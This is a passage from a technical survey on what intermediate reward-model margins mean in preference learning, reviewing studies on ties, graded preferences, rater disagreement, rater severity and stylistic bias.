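| Type of pair | Pairs | Correlation with human estimates | Average absolute error |
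|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.163 |
| Many valid answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.263 |
| Distinguishable answers | 124 | 0.640 | 0.244 |
| Indistinguishable answers | 26 | 0.631 | 0.176 |

The abstract describes the correlation as weak for both kinds of ambiguity, but the figures support this only for prompts with many valid answers. The correlation for these prompts is lower partly because two of the six datasets were not used to train the reward model. On those two, it was only 0.251. On the four training datasets, it was 0.691, compared with 0.835 for prompts with one correct answer.

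For paraphrases, the correlation was about the same as for other pairs, and the absolute error was smaller. This mildly supports the closeness view, because it suggests that the reward model gave fairly modest margins to answers that hardly differed. But there were only 26 pairs, so the correlation of 0.631 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.82. The human figures are also three people's guesses about a population, not a poll of it.

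Padmakumar and colleagues then tried to add the missing information about closeness. They had Llama 3 70B judge every training pair ten times and changed the loss to −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where m is 1 if all ten judgements agree and 0 if they split evenly. The retrained model therefore had to separate the scores further on pairs where the judgements were unanimous. Its correlation with the human estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with many valid answers and hardly changed on prompts with only one. The repeated judgements, even though they came from a language model, evidently contained information about these pairs that the single binary labels lacked.

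### When one rater could defend either choice

A split vote may also hide uncertainty within each rater. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where one person considers more than one rating correct. The item may lack context, or the instructions may only partly define a property such as toxicity, so that a comment is toxic on one interpretation and harmless on another.

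Most rating tasks force the rater to pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking for a response set, which contains every option the rater finds reasonable. Their model links forced choices to response sets through the probability that a rater with a given response set will pick each option in it when forced to choose.

If 60 of 100 raters choose A and 40 choose B, the votes could come from groups with very different views. In one possible group, 60 raters find only A defensible and 40 find only B defensible. In another, 20 find only A defensible, and the other 80 find both defensible and split evenly. Both groups produce a margin of 0.4, but most raters consider the answers close only in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot determine which sets of answers raters find defensible unless the task has an option for every possible set. For a choice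 between two answers, this means adding an "either" option and telling raters to use it whenever both are reasonable. Standard preference data lacks this option, so no amount of it can distinguish the two groups.

The difference affects the choice of an LLM judge. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In it, judges selected by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 per cent worse than judges selected by response sets. In a toxicity task, Mistral Small agreed most closely with people's response sets but ranked second worst when Guerdan and colleagues used forced choices.

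### Ties as a third outcome

Statisticians have long had models for comparisons that can end in a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces them to Glenn and David, who in 1960 added a threshold to Thurstone's rule. Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. With m for the margin r_A − r_B and a parameter θ of at least 1, their rule is

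P(A preferred) = σ(m − log θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(−m − log θ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) interprets the threshold log θ as the gap below which a judge can't tell two competitors apart. When θ = 1, ties disappear and the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule returns. Davidson's alternative of 1970 gives the three outcomes probabilities proportional to e^(r_A), e^(r_B) and ν·e^((r_A + r_B)/2), where ν controls how common ties are. In both models, ties are most likely when the margin is zero.

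Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, brought the Rao–Kupper rule to reward modelling. They considered annotators whose preferences follow this rule but who have to name a winner, and assumed that they break ties at random. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model then learns a probability equal to P(A preferred) plus half of P(tie). The table shows the result for θ = 2.

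| True margin | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Margin learned without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 32% | 23% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 16% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 1.83 |
| 4 | 96% | 3% | 1% | 3.79 |

The learned margins understate the underlying gap between two answers by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. The margins are still in the correct order, and a learned margin of 0.90 still predicts forced choices exactly.

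Liu, Ge and Zhu show that ties are common by citing an earlier study of ten reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Many pairs had average margins close to zero. In one, a user wants help with a running routine, and both answers ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. The average margin was 0.0027, and the answers seem interchangeable. Another pair, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, had an average margin of 0.0, although one answer lists themes from the novel and the other spends much of its length on poverty in today's society. The ten margins also varied more for this pair, with a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the running pair. An average near zero can therefore occur when reward models rank the answers differently, as well as when the answers are alike.

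Liu, Ge and Zhu had open-weight language models label ties in an existing preference dataset, then fine-tuned models with and without the tie outcome. The models trained with ties consistently did better. The researchers had no dataset in which people had labelled ties, so the experiment shows that tie labels are useful but not that human ties follow the Rao–Kupper curve.

These models also assume the closeness view, because they use the same θ for every pair, so the chance of a tie depends only on the margin. Suppose half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B on one pair, while every rater declares a tie on another. The pairs would both get a margin of zero, and the model would predict the same share of ties for both. If people declared far more ties on some pairs than on others with the same margin, the margin could not be a complete measure of closeness.

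### Slightly better and significantly better

Annotators can also indicate closeness by grading their preference. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert each grade into a number z between 0 and 1 and minimise

−z log σ(m) − (1 − z) log σ(−m).

A tie becomes 0.5, and "slightly better" becomes 0.75, a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. The method assumes that the grades for a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If they do, finer grades give the same expected loss as binary labels, with less random variation. In experiments, reward models trained with finer grades were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including some tied pairs also helped. By contrast, Liu, Pan and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the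 pairs in the bottom two.

The number 0.75 is a choice. Bradley–Terry margins measure how reliably people prefer an answer, which need not match how much better they think it is. For example, an answer that corrects a single typing error is only slightly better, yet perhaps 95 per cent of raters would choose it, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.9. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer. This would make the labels consistent with the loss, but annotators would then have to predict what other people prefer.

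Afsharrad and colleagues learn the meaning of the grades from the data instead. Their scale has seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (significantly better). In the symmetric version of the model, three thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ and their mirror images divide the possible margins into seven intervals. The probability of a tie is

P(0) = σ(ζ₁ − m) − σ(−ζ₁ − m),

and the probability of a positive grade k is

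P(k) = σ(ζ_(k+1) − m) − σ(ζ_k − m),

with ζ₄ set to infinity. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's grade. With only one threshold, this is the Rao–Kupper rule with ζ₁ = log θ. For illustration, let the thresholds be 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A margin of 1 then implies a 20 per cent chance of a tie, 24 per cent for the lowest positive grade, 26 per cent for the middle one and 12 per cent for the highest, which leaves 18 per cent for grades in favour of the other answer.

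They trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which contain human grades. They compared their method with simpler ways of using the grades, such as requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences. Across both datasets and two benchmarks, the symmetric version of their method had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. The introduction gives a higher figure of about 85 per cent within one level on held-out data. These results suggest that margins can carry information about how close two answers seem to people when a model is trained to encode it.

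It is less clear whether ordinary margins contain the same information. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the margins of three finished reward models, and the best model's predictions were within one level of the correct grade on 48.7 per cent of pairs. But two of the three predicted the exact grade less often than the 14 per cent expected from random guessing among seven levels. The fitted thresholds probably failed to generalize to new pairs, which would make this a poor test of the margins. All three models were also trained using the grades, so the comparison did not include a reward model trained only on binary labels.

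### A range of possible ratings

A single score can't express uncertainty about an answer's quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces it with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, which the researchers read off a language model's probabilities for the nine digits. If p_A(s) is the probability that answer A deserves rating s, then

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_s p_A(s) · P(B's rating is below s).

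Training maximises this probability for the chosen answer in each pair.

The extra detail distinguishes cases that have the same margin. Suppose A certainly deserves a 6. If B deserves a 5 with 60 per cent probability and a 7 with 40 per cent, A wins 60 per cent of the time and the answers are close. If B deserves a 1 with 60 per cent probability and a 9 with 40 per cent, A still wins 60 per cent of the time, but B is either much worse or much better than A. A binary label for this pair is equally likely in both cases, so the model has to learn the difference from comparisons with other answers or from direct ratings.

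The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 samples, mostly from public preference datasets. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 per cent on four benchmarks, against 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. A model of the same size trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 per cent lower. The researchers then added labels that marked answers as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to put its probability in the matching third of the scale. On RewardBench, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26.7 per cent for the original Qwen model, 10.6 after training on preferences and 5.2 with the quality labels. The calibration test did not include a Bradley–Terry model. It also grouped the ratings into the same three quality levels, so it has little bearing on small differences between answers.

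This likelihood handles truly equal answers awkwardly. Two answers can receive the same rating, but a binary label never records a tie, so the loss penalises any probability that the ratings coincide. For two indistinguishable answers considered in isolation, the model would minimise the loss by spreading each answer's probability evenly over all nine ratings, which would represent their closeness as complete uncertainty about quality. Each answer would then have a 4 in 9 chance of being rated higher.

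### Whether the margins have the right scale

A reward model trained on binary labels may rank answers well but have margins of the wrong size. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) objects that a gap of 1,000 on one prompt need not mean a stronger preference than a gap of 1 on another, and rejects using score gaps to measure preference strength. This objection is too general, because training limits margins wherever annotators sometimes disagree with the majority. If an annotator preferred an answer scored 1,000 lower, the loss on that label would be 1,000. Where annotators always agree, margins of 10 and 1,000 both have almost zero loss, so the labels don't determine which is right.

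The loss also only weakly constrains margins in the intermediate range. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, predictions of 55 per cent and 83 per cent have nearly the same expected loss, 0.66, against a minimum of 0.61. The corresponding margins, 0.2 and 1.6, span almost the entire intermediate range. Two reward models could therefore have the same loss and the same rankings while one made the answers look almost equal and the other made the choice look fairly clear.

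Afsharrad and colleagues found badly scaled margins in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on HelpSteer2. The model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, with an average margin of 3.8, which implies 98 per cent confidence, and some margins as high as 20. Longer training may be one reason for the contrast with Bai and colleagues, who typically went through their data once. Afsharrad and colleagues went through theirs eight times, which gives a network more opportunity to memorise single labels and push their margins outwards. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) shows similar overconfidence on near-equal pairs in a policy trained directly on binary preferences.

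Defenders of the closeness view can reply that ties and graded labels fix the scale. With enough raters on one pair, the Rao–Kupper rule yields both the margin and the threshold:

m = ½[logit P(A preferred) − logit P(B preferred)]

log θ = −½[logit P(A preferred) + logit P(B preferred)],

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). If 45 per cent prefer A, 23 per cent prefer B and the rest declare a tie, the margin is about 0.5 and θ is about 2. A forced choice would reveal only a split of roughly 61 to 39.

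The reply works better for the relative sizes of margins than for their absolute sizes. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if their model places every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They penalise large thresholds to prevent this growth. The grades determine whether a margin falls in the interval for "about equal" or "slightly better", but the penalty helps to determine whether that margin is 0.5 or 5.

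Their model made 282 errors on RewardBench, fewer than the ordinary model's 433, and its average margin on those errors was only 0.5. They conclude that the remaining errors concern ambiguous pairs. A penalty that shrank the whole scale would also produce small margins on errors, so this average needs to be compared with the learned thresholds or with the margins on correctly ranked pairs. Ranking benchmarks can't show which explanation is right either. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training grade by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original grades.

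## The view that intermediate margins record disagreement between raters

Annotators can split 60 to 40 over two answers even when none of them considers the choice close. Suppose a user asks how to speed up an old laptop. One answer gives the most likely fix in two sentences, and the other lists twelve fixes with instructions. If 60 per cent of annotators firmly prefer the short answer and 40 per cent firmly prefer the long one, their pooled labels fit a margin of about 0.4 in favour of the short answer. On this view, the margin reflects how many annotators prefer each answer and doesn't measure how sure any one of them is.

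The personal-bias derivation of the Bradley–Terry rule directly supports this view because it assumes that each annotator always makes the same choice when shown the same pair. If the view also holds for trained reward models, pairs that divide raters should have smaller margins than pairs on which they agree.

### One score for several groups

The vote-share argument works for a single pair, but a reward model gives each answer one score, which is used in every comparison that includes that answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) studies what happens to these scores when raters differ in ways the model cannot observe. Such differences, which the paper calls hidden context, may be in raters' taste, expertise or instructions. Instructions differ, for example, when a dataset mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness.

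They proved that, if the data cover all pairs of answers equally, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count. This is an old voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of votes against all the others. The reason is visible in the condition for the lowest loss. If p(A, B) is the share of people who prefer A to B, the best-fitting scores satisfy

Σ_B σ(r_A − r_B) = Σ_B p(A, B)

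for every answer A. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for A, and the right side is the number it actually gets, so an answer with more wins needs a higher score.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 60 per cent of the vote against each of the others, for a total score of 1.2. Answer B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, for a total score of 1.4. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A.

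| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Best-fitting margin | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | −0.31 | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 1.24 | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 1.55 | 82% |

The margin between A and B is intermediate, but the answer that most raters reject has the higher score. The margins for A versus C and B versus C are similar, even though raters are divided on the first comparison and agree on the second. More labels would not help, because no three scores can reproduce these three vote shares.

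The theorem concerns repeated comparisons among the same answers, but most answers in a reward model's training data appear only once. For these answers, any compromise between raters' preferences has to depend on features that many answers share. A network that learns from thousands of pairs how much people like detail in general will apply that estimate to prompts where people disagree about detail.

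Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide distribution indicates that hidden context matters. They tried this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where an answer to a dangerous request may be good by one standard and terrible by the other. They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Penalising answers with uncertain scores made the reward models less likely to score a harmful answer above a safe one.

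Many developers also keep only the majority's choice before training, which discards the vote share. If 70 per cent of the population prefer A, a majority of a random panel of three will prefer A 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of a panel of five 84 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to the decisions of five-person panels would therefore have a margin of about 1.6, while the population's vote share implies 0.85.

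### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who either declared a tie or chose one answer as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated each answer separately. The paper counts a one-point difference between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

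*Diverging Preferences* calls a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. About 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer was significantly preferred by at least one annotator. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 omits pairs with high disagreement, so reward models trained on it are not trained on many of these cases.

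Three of the researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task: the answers address different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
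| Format: whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

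Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators may favour long answers on average, but individuals often disagree about the right length for a given prompt. One MultiPref user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. A reward model that has learned the average taste for length would apply it to this pair too, so a stylistic cue and a real difference in taste can both be present in the same pair.

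Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and few from simple noise. The rate of disagreement doesn't establish this, because four raters with the same tastes who each independently picked the better answer 88 per cent of the time would still fail to be unanimous on 40 per cent of pairs. Significant preferences on both sides are better evidence because they are harder to attribute to near-indifference. The taxonomy also helps, but it is based on what the researchers saw in the answers, and they did not ask the annotators for their reasons. The sorting was also only moderately reliable, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

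### Margins on contested pairs

The researchers then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They trained some with the Bradley–Terry loss and others to predict the ratings by regression. For each method, they trained one version on aggregated labels and another on every individual label. The tests on MultiPref also included two large public reward models.

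The next table shows how strongly the models favoured one answer when annotators agreed. "Agreed preferences" are pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, and "agreed ties" are pairs that most annotators called equal. The percentages are the average implied probability for the answer the model scored higher, so they cannot fall below 50. The other figures are average score gaps, each on its own model's scale.

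| Reward model | Test data | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |
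| Regression, aggregated ratings | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression, all ratings | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The most important result for the disagreement view is that the reward models' margins were about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label. Training on all labels shrinks the margins, as the view predicts, but it shrinks them for all pairs, including those on which everyone agrees.

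"About as strongly" is a slight overstatement in at least one case. The regression model trained on aggregated ratings had an average gap of 1.22 on all contested pairs and 1.34 on those with significant preferences on both sides. The first figure is roughly midway between the gap for agreed ties (0.86) and the gap for agreed preferences (1.57), so the scores evidently contain some information about disagreement. Oddly, the gap is larger for the more sharply contested pairs. This may be because answers that provoke strong reactions tend to differ more in obvious ways, and the model responds to those differences without representing people's disagreement over them.

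The average probabilities for agreed preferences are all between 67 and 84 per cent, which is the intermediate range. These models therefore typically give intermediate margins to pairs on which people agree. Some contested pairs also have intermediate margins, but many have larger ones, and a developer who looked for disagreement only at intermediate margins would miss those.

Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by using small margins to detect sharply contested pairs. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The four kinds of model they trained had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. But each test set had perhaps 55 to 75 contested pairs, so the standard error is around 0.04 and most of these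 figures are indistinguishable from chance. If the other pairs included ties that raters agreed on, the small margins of those ties would also have lowered the AUROCs. Still, these figures don't suggest that a small margin is a useful sign of disagreement.

LLM judges behaved similarly. Given a standard prompt for comparing two answers, a judge named a winner on 73 per cent of MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and 74 per cent of pairs where they disagreed. For HelpSteer2, the figures were 65 and 57 per cent. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused it, the judge chose the compliant answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent of the time. A model that refuses whenever some users would want it to refuse would lose most of these comparisons, even though many people approve of that policy.

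### Predicting a spread of scores

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose builds on the idea of a score distribution. Their mean-variance reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. A rater's preference depends on the difference between a score drawn for A and a score drawn for B. This difference is normally distributed, with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B.

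The correlation ρ accounts for raters judging similar answers alike. During training, ρ is proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the model's predicted shares of these outcomes to the annotators' labels.

Two pairs with the same overall vote can then differ greatly in how much the score difference varies. For example, A's score could be higher than B's 60 per cent of the time in both pairs, while the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 in one and 3 in the other.

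| Outcome | Narrow spread (0.5) | Wide spread (3) |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | under 1% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 22% | 13% |
| Tie | 67% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 10% | 11% |
| B significantly better | under 1% | 23% |

A single margin of 0.4 would represent both pairs, even though most people see little difference in quality between the answers in the first, and people split into two groups that prefer different answers in the second.

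Binary labels contain much less of this information. The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, as Zhang and colleagues implemented it for comparison, treats the two scores as independent and minimises −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss depends only on the ratio, so a small gap with a narrow spread can fit a pair's labels exactly as well as a large gap with a wide spread. The model has to generalise from other pairs to distinguish these cases. The newer method can also use ties and strengths of preference.

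For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict what share of annotators would give each of the five ratings to an answer. It classifies an answer as divisive if both the lowest and the highest rating are likely.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
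| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best distributional model raises the AUROC by 0.16 from chance level. On MultiPref, this is the new mean-variance method, which loses no accuracy. On HelpSteer2, it is the classifier, which is about two percentage points less accurate than the Bradley–Terry models. The mean-variance method keeps its accuracy there but gains only 0.09. The text of the prompts and answers therefore contains some information about disagreement that the single-score models' outputs did not reflect. But with an AUROC of 0.65, the classifier still ranks a contested pair below an uncontested one about a third of the time, so it is suitable for screening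 at most.

Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, by the predicted divisiveness of five leading models' answers. They read the top 50. For 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. For six of those, one model asked the user for clarification, and that response lost in five cases.

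### Twenty-five raters per answer

Panels of three to five people give only a rough picture of a population. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each item. They took 50 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 15 varied answers to each from different language models. Annotators rated these 750 answers from 1 to 5. In a separate task, annotators compared 500 pairs of answers and could choose a strong preference, a slight preference or similar quality. Annotators often disagreed, and for some pairs they chose every option nearly equally often.

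The rank correlation between reward models' scores and mean human ratings averaged 0.33 across six models, ranging from 0.08 to 0.46. The probability of an answer under an ordinary language model, with no preference training for scoring, correlated slightly better with the ratings, averaging 0.36. For pairs, the correlation between score gaps and human preferences averaged 0.20.

Jiang and colleagues report that the scores match human ratings less well when answers are similar in quality. The size of the drop depends on how one picks the similar answers. The table gives the average for reward models when the researchers kept the answers with the most tightly clustered ratings, first within each prompt and then across all prompts. For comparison, the last column gives a calculation that assumes scores and ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.33 and keeps only the middle of the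 range of ratings.

| Share of answers kept | Similar within each prompt | Similar across all prompts | Expected from the narrower range alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Any imperfect measure correlates less with quality when the range of quality narrows, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than in the general population. The large drop in the third column is about the size this effect would produce, so it gives little reason to think that reward models handle similar answers worse than their overall accuracy implies. The correlation barely falls when the selection takes place within prompts, perhaps because differences between prompts remain in the data and keep it high.

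The results for disagreement are also less uniform than they first appear. Among the 120 answers with the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly the 25 ratings are spread over the five levels), the average correlation was 0.29. It fell to 0.18 for the top 60 and to −0.07 for the top 30. Jiang and colleagues state that other measures of disagreement lead to the same conclusion, but when they ranked answers by the share of annotators who did not choose the most common rating, the correlation was 0.38 for the top 30, higher than for the full set. With only 30 answers, a correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 either way, so neither top-30 figure deserves much weight.

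For pairs, the study defines disagreement as

1 − (larger camp + ½ · ties) / all votes,

where the larger camp is the number of people who prefer the more popular answer. Twelve votes against thirteen give a disagreement of 0.48. If all 25 people call the answers similar, the formula gives 0.5, which is higher. It thus measures how close the vote is to even and treats unanimous indifference as the height of disagreement. On the 65 per cent of pairs with the highest values, the correlation for the best reward model fell from 0.40 to 0.17. That decline mixes ambiguity with opposed tastes, and narrowing the range of human preferences would again account for some of it. The raw votes, which include the "similar" responses, could separate the two.

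The study does establish that when many people rate the same open-ended answers, they often disagree, and that differences in reward-model scores only loosely track even their average preference. For example, an intermediate margin between two metaphors about time is a poor estimate of how 25 people would vote on them.

### Harsh raters and opposed tastes

Some disagreement between raters disappears once we adjust for how strict each one is.

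| Raters | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 5 | 3 |
| Harsh rater | 4 | 2 |
| Rater who likes brevity | 5 | 3 |
| Rater who likes detail | 3 | 5 |

The lenient and harsh raters give different marks but agree that the short answer is two points better. The other two raters have the same average mark, so neither is harsher, but they disagree about which answer is better.

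The many-facet Rasch model, an extension of the Rasch model from item response theory, deals with the first case. For ratings in ordered categories, it sets

log(P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

Here θ_n is the quality of answer n, δ_i is the difficulty of criterion i, α_j is the severity of rater j, and τ_k is the extra hurdle for reaching category k. If the other terms add up to 0.5, a rater with a severity of −1 is 4.5 times as likely to give the higher of two neighbouring marks as the lower one, while a rater with a severity of 1 is 0.6 times as likely. Given enough overlap between raters, statisticians can estimate α_j and subtract it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied this model to AI evaluation to correct human ratings for rater effects.

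Severity matters when different people rate the two answers, or when a developer trains on absolute marks. It has little bearing on comparisons by a single rater, because α_j applies to both answers and cancels:

(θ_A − δ_i − α_j − τ_k) − (θ_B − δ_i − α_j − τ_k) = θ_A − θ_B.

The contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are therefore hard to attribute to harshness. In both datasets, the measure of disagreement starts from each annotator's own preference between the two answers. (Severity can still blur a preference at the ends of the rating scale, where a lenient rater might give both answers a 5.)

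With only a severity term for each rater, the model would estimate that the short and long answers in the lower half of the table are equally good and would treat the raters' opposed two-point preferences as noise. An interaction term can represent those preferences by letting a rater's severity depend on what is being rated.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show how much a single severity value can leave out. They asked nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, to rate social media comments for hatefulness. The comments came from a corpus of 50,070 that 11,143 people had already rated on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They took their scale from a Rasch model of the human ratings. Here, a severe rater needs more convincing that a comment is hateful.

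All nine language models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. In a group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52. If severity were the only difference, subtracting one number per model would align its ratings with people's.

When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed the models' severity to vary with the question, 30 of 90 interaction terms were statistically significant. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more freely than their general severity would suggest, but mostly applied the labels for dehumanisation, violence and genocide less freely. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, with 82 of 126 terms significant. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their overall severity implied, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. Subtracting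 an average severity would not remove these differences.

Reversing the order of the questions also made most models more severe, significantly so for four of them. For one, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next, more hateful category fell by almost half. A severity estimate can therefore include an effect of the questionnaire, which an analyst could mistake for a lasting trait of the rater.

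These ratings are of hateful comments written by people, so the numbers do not carry over to chatbot answers, but the method does. A similar analysis of preference data would fit a term for how each annotator weighs length, format or willingness to refuse. Those terms would show whether 60 to 40 splits divide annotators into the same groups from one pair to the next. A reward model trained on pooled labels has no input that identifies the rater, so its margins cannot show this.

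## The view that intermediate margins record style rather than quality

On this view, many intermediate margins come from small bonuses that the reward model has learned to give for length, formatting or tone. Suppose two explanations of compound interest are equally accurate and clear, but one uses bullet points and the other uses paragraphs. A reward model that has learned a small bonus for bullet points will score the first one higher, and the margin will look just like one produced by a small difference in quality.

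### A small weight in a close pair

The mechanism is easiest to see if we split each score into a quality term q and a style term w·s. Here s measures a surface feature, and w is the weight the reward model has learned for it. The margin is then

r_A − r_B = (q_A − q_B) + w(s_A − s_B).

Let s be 1 if an answer has bullet points and 0 otherwise, and let w be 0.6. In both pairs below, A is the better answer and only B has bullet points.

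| Pair | Quality term | Style term | Margin | Implied preference for A without the style term | Implied preference for A with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 95% | 92% |
| Close | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 55% | 40% |

The bonus for bullet points hardly matters in the clear pair, but in the close pair it ranks the worse answer first. If the answers were equally good, the bonus would be the entire margin, and the model would give the bulleted answer a 65 per cent chance of being preferred.

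*What to Edit Next* (2026), a paper on chatbots that suggest image edits, tested its reward model for clicks on ten suggestions, each paired with a padded version that described the same edit in more words. The model scored the padded version higher all ten times. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "oversensitivity" for this tendency to give equally good answers different scores.

Style need not make up a larger share of intermediate margins than of large ones. Suppose the quality and style terms vary independently from pair to pair, and both follow a normal distribution around zero. Style then contributes the same fraction, on average, to margins of every size. The size of the margin does affect how often the higher-scoring answer is the worse one, as the table shows for a quality term with a standard deviation of 2.

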